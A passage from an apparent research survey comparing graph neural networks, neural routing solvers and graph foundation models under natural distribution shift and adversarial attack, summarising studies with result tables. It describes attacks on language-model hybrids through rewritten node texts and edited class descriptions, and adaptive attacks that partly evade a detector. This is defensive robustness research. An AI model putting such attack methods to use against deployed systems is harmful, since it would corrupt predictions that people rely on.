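| Chordal cycle | 0.95 | 0.72 | 20.0 (25%) | 6.75 (8%) |

The two tests rank the architectures the same way on these three patterns. The architectures are nearly equal on triangles, and PPGN is worse on both four-node patterns, which its theory does not cover. For I²-GNN, the patterns also have the same order of difficulty in both tests by relative error, with triangles easiest and 4-cycles hardest. By absolute error, however, chordal cycles are hardest under shift.

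The agreement does not extend to every pattern. For groups of four fully connected nodes, I²-GNN's error under shift was 21.1 and PPGN's was 7.9. The models tested under attack and those tested under shift were trained separately on different kinds of graph, so no trained model was tested both ways. The results show that architectures weak in one test tend to be weak in the other, at least for some patterns, but they do not show that hardening a model against attack would help it count in denser graphs.

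The shift was far larger than any change the attack could make. A 10-node graph has 45 pairs of nodes, so the average number of edges rises from 13.5 to 36, an increase of 167%, and the expected number of triangles rises from about 3 to 61. The sparse training graphs rarely had counts that high, but a model that had really learned to count should still have counted correctly. Errors within the training distribution were at most 0.1 for the patterns in the table.

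Campi and colleagues tested whether the last layers caused the errors by retraining only those layers on dense graphs. Errors fell sharply but remained five to nine times as high as those of models trained on dense graphs from the start. The earlier layers had therefore also failed to learn a representation that works across densities.

These results give some support to treating an attack as a shift. At the 25% budget, edits that had to keep the count unchanged tended to produce graphs with more edges than the originals, the same direction as the change from 0.3 to 0.8. In this case, the attack pointed towards a weakness that also appeared in the shift test.

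### The same routing models under attack and shift

*Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison, because it tests the same trained models under both adversarial perturbation and natural distribution shift. It uses POMO, an attention model that compares every city with every other and builds a route one city at a time. The attack moves the cities to make POMO's routes worse, without having to keep them close to their original positions, and a classical solver then computes the new optimal route.

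All the models trained on problems with 100 cities scattered uniformly over a square. For the shifted tests, Zhou and colleagues rotated some of the cities, pushed cities away from a random centre as if by an explosion, or used 200 cities. The table shows how much longer the models' routes were than the optimal routes.

| Test | POMO, % | Adversarial training, one model, % | Adversarial training, three models, % | HAC, three models, % | CNF, three models, % |
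|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Attacked | 35.80 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Rotation | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Explosion | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 200 cities | 1.66 | 2.67 | 2.36 | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Plain adversarial training cut the gap under attack by a factor of about 100 but made the routes worse on every shifted test. Under rotation, the routes were worse mostly because the model had become worse in general. Its gap rose by 0.28 points from its level on uniform instances, compared with 0.33 for ordinary POMO. With 200 cities, the gap rose by 2.30 points, compared with 1.51 for ordinary POMO, so adversarial training made the model more sensitive to size.

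HAC and CNF improved on both attacked and shifted problems. HAC mixes clean and attacked problems in training and gives more weight to hard ones. CNF, Zhou and colleagues' own method, trains three models together, aims some attacks at whichever model is currently best, and uses a small network to assign training problems to the models. Its answer to each problem is the shortest of the three models' routes.

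CNF gained 0.28 points under rotation but only 0.03 on uniform problems, so better routes in general cannot explain the gain under rotation. Having three models is not enough either, because three models with plain adversarial training did slightly worse than POMO under both rotation and explosion. The important difference may be that HAC and CNF also trained on clean problems, while plain adversarial training did not. However, there is no comparison with three ordinary POMO models. The attack could also move cities a long way, so the gains may come more from training on varied layouts than from resistance to the worst case.

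The pattern was similar on 39 problems from TSPLIB, a standard collection of real-world instances. CNF found shorter routes than POMO on 30 and longer ones on 8. The model trained with plain adversarial training found shorter routes than POMO on 13 and longer ones on 25.

Newer routing solvers still perform worse when the layout changes. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) compares four solvers on seven layouts. LEHD's gap rose from 3.3% on uniform problems to 6.7% on clustered ones. The older Attention Model had a smaller gap than POMO on uniform problems (21.9% versus 40.0%) but a larger one on clustered problems (74.6% versus 59.4%).

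Improving on this may not require attacks. In *MixRoute*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on uniform problems and changed how it normalises its hidden vectors. The model scales each city's vector using statistics from the training batch, the single problem and the vector itself, and learns how to mix the three results. They built a benchmark with 179 shifts in city positions, demand, vehicle capacity and delivery times, and report the best results among the neural solvers they compared. They describe no attack on the model, so it is unclear whether a few badly placed cities could still ruin a route.

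## Graph foundation models and language-model hybrids under corruption, shift and attack

Most of the models discussed so far learn one task from one graph or one family of graphs. Researchers pre-train a graph foundation model on many graphs from different fields, such as citation networks, molecules and collections of facts, and then adapt it to new ones. The evidence so far doesn't show that this broad training makes a model robust in general, because models that hold up well in one test often do badly in another. The evidence is also incomplete, because only a few models appear in both the studies of natural shift and the studies of attacks.

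### How one model reads many graphs

The features of a paper in Cora are word counts, while the feature of an atom in a molecule is its element, so their feature matrices have no columns in common. One solution is to describe every node in words and pass the description through a text encoder, a language model that turns any text into a fixed-length vector. Another is to ignore the features and compute each node's vector from the links alone.

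The models differ in what they do next. OFA adds a node for each class to the graph and predicts which of these nodes the target node should link to. GFT matches each node's surroundings to a codebook, a fixed vocabulary of patterns learned in pre-training. LLaGA, a language-model hybrid, converts a node's neighbourhood into a sequence of vectors, which the language model processes as if they were words. SFT-neighbor, a simpler hybrid, puts the texts of a node and up to six neighbours into a prompt, and a fine-tuned language model outputs a class name.

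### Random noise and deleted edges

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of these models under natural shift. Its benchmark, GRL-Safety, tests twelve methods on twenty-five datasets. The methods are five foundation models, three ordinary GNNs, two methods that pre-train without labels (BGRL and GraphMAE), and DeepWalk and Node2vec, which learn a vector for each node from random walks and use no features. The benchmark also covers class imbalance, fairness and explanations.

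In the benchmark, Guo and colleagues corrupt the graphs at random by adding noise to every node's features, up to twice the features' standard deviation, or by deleting up to half of the edges. They don't test adaptive attacks, so the results don't show how the models would fare against an adversary.

The next table shows how much accuracy six of the methods lost at the highest level of damage, averaged over four graphs. The last column shows how much they lost under a degree shift (explained below) on a network of history books.

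| Method | Feature noise, points lost | Half the edges deleted, points lost | Degree shift, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | – | 9.63 | 9.75 |
| Node2vec | – | 9.84 | 9.85 |
| Graph attention network | 1.29 | 1.51 | 3.07 |
| GIT | 9.47 | 3.00 | 2.04 |
| UniGraph2 | 5.23 | 1.42 | 2.94 |
| OFA | 11.98 | 5.89 | 4.02 |

Randomly deleting half the edges barely affected the attention network. Random deletion removes roughly the same fraction of same-class and other-class neighbours, so the average over the remaining neighbours stays close to the original. DeepWalk and Node2vec don't use node features, so they can't use them to compensate for missing edges. The foundation models (GIT, UniGraph2 and OFA) were no more robust than the attention network, and feature noise hurt all three far more than edge deletion did.

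### Degree, time and unseen entities

For the degree shift, Guo and colleagues train on the 60% of nodes with the most neighbours and test on the 20% with the fewest. As with edge deletion, the model has to classify nodes with little neighbourhood information, but the nodes are different ones and all their edges are genuine.

In the table, methods that lost more to edge deletion also tended to lose more to the degree shift. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are reversed, is 0.83 across the six methods. DeepWalk and Node2vec account for most of the agreement. Without them the correlation falls to 0.4, and a correlation over four methods is very weak evidence. The safest conclusion is that a model with no features performs worse when edges are scarce, whether from deletion or from the degree shift.

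The size of the drop often depended more on the graph than on the method. Under the degree shift, GFT lost 1.4 points on PubMed, 12.3 on CiteSeer and 17.9 on arXiv. GraphMAE had the smallest average drop over the six graphs in the main comparison, at 6.75 points, and the two random-walk methods had the largest.

In the time split, models are trained on arXiv papers up to 2010 and tested on papers from 2017 onwards. OFA had the smallest drop, at 9.6 points.

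The last kind of shift uses knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as a city and its country. The model completes a fact by ranking candidate entities that were not in its training data for that graph. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right entity always comes first and 0.1 if it always comes tenth. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, BGRL scored highest with 0.231 and OFA lowest with 0.075. On FB15K237, a graph of general facts, OFA scored highest with 0.186, while BGRL scored 0.088.

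The pre-trained models' scores on the time and unseen-entity tests may be inflated. Their shared pre-training data include arXiv, WN18RR and FB15K237, and Guo and colleagues hold out the test entities only from the later training on each knowledge graph. The pre-training data may therefore have included the "unseen" entities and the later arXiv papers. The ordinary GNNs had no pre-training, so they did not have this advantage.

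### Why the size of a drop can mislead

A molecule's scaffold is its core structure of rings and the links between them. Guo and colleagues compare a random split of a molecular dataset with one whose test molecules have scaffolds that don't appear in the training set. The BACE task is to predict whether a molecule blocks a particular enzyme. The scores are ROC-AUC, for which random guessing gives 50%.

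The last column of the next table gives each method's distance from a straight line fitted to the ten methods' scores, following Taori and colleagues' idea of effective robustness. On this line, one extra point on the random split corresponds to 0.57 extra points on new scaffolds.

| Method | Random split, % | New scaffolds, % | Drop, points | Distance from the trend, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
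| GraphSAGE | 66.7 | 56.9 | 9.7 | +3.9 |
| UniGraph2 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 11.7 | +2.6 |
| GCN | 64.5 | 52.1 | 12.3 | +0.3 |
| Graph attention network | 62.9 | 48.1 | 14.7 | −2.8 |
| GFT | 70.0 | 54.3 | 15.7 | −0.6 |
| OFA | 84.0 | 66.6 | 17.3 | +3.8 |
| GIT | 82.8 | 65.2 | 17.5 | +3.0 |
| GraphMAE | 76.5 | 54.3 | 22.2 | −4.3 |
| LLaGA | 79.0 | 56.0 | 23.0 | −4.0 |
| BGRL | 85.3 | 61.7 | 23.6 | −1.9 |

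GraphSAGE had the smallest drop and BGRL the largest, but BGRL still scored almost five points higher on new scaffolds, so it is the better choice of the two for a chemist. GraphSAGE's drop was small partly because it started less than 17 points above random guessing, compared with 35 points for BGRL.

GraphSAGE scored higher on new scaffolds than its random-split score would predict. OFA exceeded its prediction by almost the same margin, although its score dropped nearly twice as much as GraphSAGE's between the random split and new scaffolds. OFA also had the highest score on new scaffolds. LLaGA and GraphMAE scored clearly lower than predicted. These predictions come from a line fitted to ten methods, so they are only a rough guide, but they separate these cases better than the drop alone.

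### Rankings across the shift tests

Guo and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on which part of the graph changes and on how the model uses that part. Their complete results for molecules and knowledge graphs make it possible to check how far the rankings agree:

| Rankings compared, ten methods each | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Score on new scaffolds, BACE and Tox21 | 0.77 |
| Drop on new scaffolds, BACE and Tox21 | 0.43 |
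| Score on unseen entities, WN18RR and FB15K237 | −0.44 |

With ten methods, a correlation must be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the top one is. Methods that scored well on new scaffolds in BACE also did so in Tox21, a toxicity dataset, but the size of a method's drop on one is a poor guide to its drop on the other. The drops on Tox21 were all between 5.4 and 7.5 points, so small differences determine their order. The two knowledge graphs test the same kind of shift, but their results show no reliable agreement.

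### A possible conflict between stability and generalisation

There may also be a theoretical reason to expect these goals to conflict. Guo, Spitzel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing GNNs with Tokenized Mixture of Experts*, split a graph's features into a smooth part $X_L$, which varies little between neighbours, and a rough part $X_H$, which varies a lot. They study models of the form

$$f(G,X) = h(X_L + \eta X_H),$$

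where $\eta$ sets how much the model uses the rough part. Suppose that a perturbation can move $X_H$ by at most $\rho$, and that $h$ can magnify a change by at most a factor $L_h$. To guarantee that the output moves by no more than $\varepsilon$, the model must satisfy

$$\eta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{L_h\,\rho}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $L_h = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the model can use at most a fifth of the rough part. This may be harmless on a citation graph, where the rough part is mostly noise. But if the labels in a new environment depend on the rough part, no choice of $h$ within the same limits can bring the error there below a certain level.

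The theorem applies only to this family of models and assumes that at least one test environment needs the rough part. It shows that enforcing stability can reduce accuracy under shift, but not that it always does. The proposed remedy, STEM-GNN, sends different nodes through different sub-networks, so a single value of $\eta$ does not have to suit every graph. It reportedly achieves a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness to degree and homophily shift and to feature and edge perturbations.

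### Attacks on text and on edges

Other studies cover the attacks that GRL-Safety leaves out. In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) attacked ordinary GNNs, graph defences and language-model hybrids on ten graphs whose nodes carry text, drawn from academic, web, social and shopping networks. They compared only models with similar clean accuracy, which avoids much of the problem with comparing accuracy drops.

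The main structure attack changes 20% of the edges after training. It is prepared on a GCN, and every model then receives the edited graph. In the text attack, a language model rewrites the texts of 40% of the test nodes so that the texts no longer fit the nodes' original classes. The GCN and APPNP in this table use word counts as features.

| Model | WikiCS: clean, % | Edges attacked, % | Texts rewritten, % | CiteSeer: clean, % | Edges attacked, % | Texts rewritten, % |
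|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 20.4 | 78.5 | 73.9 | 54.9 | 60.7 |
| APPNP | 80.5 | 57.4 | 50.2 | 71.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 |
| SFT-neighbor | 87.8 | 86.0 | 51.5 | 76.2 | 71.5 | 43.8 |

On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, the GCN's performance collapsed when edges were changed but barely fell when the texts were rewritten. SFT-neighbor showed the opposite pattern. APPNP, which keeps more of each node's own information than a GCN does, performed much worse under either change. Lei and colleagues found this trade-off between robustness to edge changes and robustness to text changes across their models, including many graph defences. A defence that relies less on edges has to rely more on text, which makes it more vulnerable to attacks on the text.

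SFT-neighbor lost 36 points to the rewritten texts on WikiCS. It would have lost about 35 if it had misclassified every rewritten article that it previously got right, and nothing else, so it must have followed the new text nearly every time. This may not be a mistake, because the rewriting model was instructed to produce a text that does not belong to the original class, and if an article's subject really changed, the new class would be right. As with over-robustness to edges, the scoring counts keeping the original label as a success even if the subject changed.

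The trade-off also depends on the graph. On PubMed, the texts alone nearly determine the class, and the edge attack lowered SFT-neighbor's accuracy only from 95.1% to 94.7%.

Poisoning hurt the hybrids more. When Lei and colleagues replaced the texts of 80% of the training nodes in CiteSeer, SFT-neighbor's accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 5% to 10% for most GNNs.

An attacker who can change both text and edges can corrupt both of the inputs a model relies on. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) tests such an attack on Cora, against GraphSAGE with the same text encoder as in GRL-Safety. GraphSAGE fell from 86.0% to 64.3% when only the text changed, to 70.2% when only the edges changed, and to 39.9% when both changed. The drop from the combined attack was larger than the other two drops added together.

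### The effect of the text encoder and the attack

GNNGuard, which cuts edges between dissimilar nodes, did much better here than in older tests. With word counts as node features, the edge attack lowered its accuracy on Cora from 82.3% to 67.2%. With vectors from RoBERTa, a modern text encoder, its accuracy was 83.6% both before and after the attack. Better text vectors separate nodes of different classes better, so the filter catches more false edges. But unchanged accuracy could also mean that the filter cut nearly every edge, as happened on Chameleon. GNNGuard still lost about 20 points of accuracy on two shopping networks.

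Lei and colleagues then restricted the attack to edges between sufficiently similar nodes. This version damaged GNNGuard most when the attack's similarity threshold was close to the defence's. The high scores are therefore partly due to testing with an attack that was not adapted to the defence, as were the older results that Mujkanovic and colleagues re-tested.

Results for the same hybrid can also conflict. Lei and colleagues place LLaGA among the models that withstand text attacks comparatively well. *TrustGLM* (2025) finds LLaGA the most vulnerable of the models tested, with accuracy on Cora falling from 87.8% to 46.7%. The two studies use different attacks, and the encoder may explain part of the gap. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, an attack that swaps individual words reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 57.3% when the attacker and the model used the same encoder, but accuracy stayed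 at 87.4% when the model used RoBERTa instead.

To avoid the trade-off, Lei and colleagues trained a language model, SFT-auto, to recognise suspicious nodes. If a node's text seems false, the model classifies the node from its neighbours. If the node differs from most of its neighbours, the model relies on its text and drops the dissimilar links. SFT-auto resisted both kinds of attack more evenly than the other models. However, Lei and colleagues instruct the model to treat text that is unclear, or that disagrees with most neighbours, as a sign of attack. A genuine paper on a new topic could show the same signs, and they did not test SFT-auto on later papers or another network.

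### Attacks on the shared representation

A graph foundation model converts every graph into the same kind of vector before making a prediction, which may create a shared weak point. In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) write such a model as $g(\Phi(x))$, where $\Phi$ maps any input graph $x$ to the shared representation and $g$ turns that representation into a prediction. They attacked six public models after training.

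Changing a model's representation directly, which an outside attacker could not do, is a different test from editing the edges, features or text that the model receives. Direct changes severely damaged all six models, but they did the same to ordinary GNNs. A plain GNN collapsed when the change reached 48% to 70% of the representation's size, and GraphAny and AnyGraph collapsed in the same range. Only OpenGraph was clearly more fragile, at 12%. It computes its representation with a singular value decomposition of the adjacency matrix. Simple classifiers trained on the same representation were just as fragile, so the weakness lies in the representation and not in the network that processes it.

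Edits to the input were less effective. The next table shows what share of its original accuracy each model lost, on the worst graph and on average. AnyGraph predicts missing links, so its loss is measured in recall.

| Model | What the attacker edits | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | Node features | 98% | 76% |
| ZeroG | Class descriptions | 69% | 32% |
| OFA | Class descriptions | 63% | 59% |
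| AnyGraph | Edges | 47% | 31% |
| OpenGraph | Edges | 30% | 17% |

GFT is missing because Kumar and Mishra attacked only its internal representation. For OFA and ZeroG, they changed a few words in the description of each class. Both models compare every node with the same descriptions, so one edit affects every node. This attack can't be used on an ordinary GNN, which has no class descriptions.

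Kumar and Mishra count a model as broken if it loses more than half its accuracy on some graph, and report that three of the six models meet this standard. OpenGraph is a fourth, because in their own comparison it lost 63% of its accuracy on PubMed when an ordinary PGD attack, prepared on a GCN, changed 20% of the edges. Their specialised attack on OpenGraph was weaker than this older PGD attack.

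Higher clean accuracy did not make these models less vulnerable to attack. Across 21 model-dataset pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy above chance and the success of a feasible attack was 0.01.

The claim of a shared weak point has only modest support, as the effect is real but small. A single change to the representation, designed on Cora and confined to the directions that the graphs share, reduced a model's accuracy on PubMed by 22%. An unconfined change of the same size reduced it by 6%, no more than a random change did.

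None of the defences held up well. The defence that worked best against an attacker unaware of it reduced GraphAny's loss from 38% to 11%, but an attacker who knew about it raised the loss back to 39%. Adding noise to GFT's representation made the attack more damaging, because the noise itself pushed nodes towards the wrong entries in the codebook.

Detection worked better. A test that measures how far an input's representation lies from clean ones distinguished attacked from clean inputs almost perfectly for GraphAny and GFT, but poorly for ZeroG. Adaptive attackers could partly evade it, but on GraphAny only by weakening their attack from 37% to 12%. Like GOOD-AT's detectors, the test might raise false alarms after a natural shift, and Kumar and Mishra did not report how it treats unattacked data that has shifted. False alarms would matter especially for foundation models, which are meant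 to work on unfamiliar graphs.

### Models tested on both sides

GRL-Safety and the study by Lei and colleagues share three models: GCN, the graph attention network and LLaGA. Both also use WikiCS, which allows a rough comparison on one graph.

| Model | Half the edges deleted at random, % | Nodes with few neighbours, % | 20% of edges attacked, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 76.9 | 68.4 | 31.5 |
| Graph attention network | 76.6 | 72.2 | 49.7 |
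| LLaGA | 72.2 | 67.7 | 67.0 |

LLaGA scored lowest under random deletion and the degree shift but highest under attack. A 20% attack lowered the two GNNs' scores far more than deleting half the edges did. The comparison under attack somewhat favours LLaGA, because Lei and colleagues prepared the attack on a GCN. But when they gave the attacker the same text encoder as the models, LLaGA still scored 60.5% and the GCN only 20.9%. The attack budget is also large, at about 43,000 edges or seven changes per article, so some edits may have altered what the edges imply about an article's class.

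OFA and GFT appear in both GRL-Safety and Kumar and Mishra's study. OFA did well under several natural shifts, with the smallest drop over time and the best score on new scaffolds in BACE, but it lost 54% of its accuracy on Cora and 63% on PubMed when the class descriptions were edited. Good results under shift therefore do not seem to protect against this attack. However, Kumar and Mishra replaced OFA's trained final network with a simple comparison of text vectors, so they did not attack quite the same model.

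GFT's results agree better across the two tests. It lost least on PubMed and far more on arXiv, both under the degree shift (1.4 and 17.9 points) and when Kumar and Mishra changed its representation directly (4% and 71% of its accuracy). The simplest explanation is that arXiv is the harder task, with 40 classes to PubMed's three. A model can look robust in both tests because the graph is easy, even if robustness in one test doesn't carry over to the other.

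These overlaps are too small to show reliably whether robustness to shift correlates with robustness to attack. With three shared models, two unrelated rankings would agree completely one time in six. A shared model can also differ between studies. GRL-Safety's LLaGA uses the language model Vicuna-7B and Lei and colleagues' uses Mistral-7B, and the two studies use different text encoders and training splits. GRL-Safety reports losses in points, whereas Kumar and Mishra report them as a share of the original accuracy.
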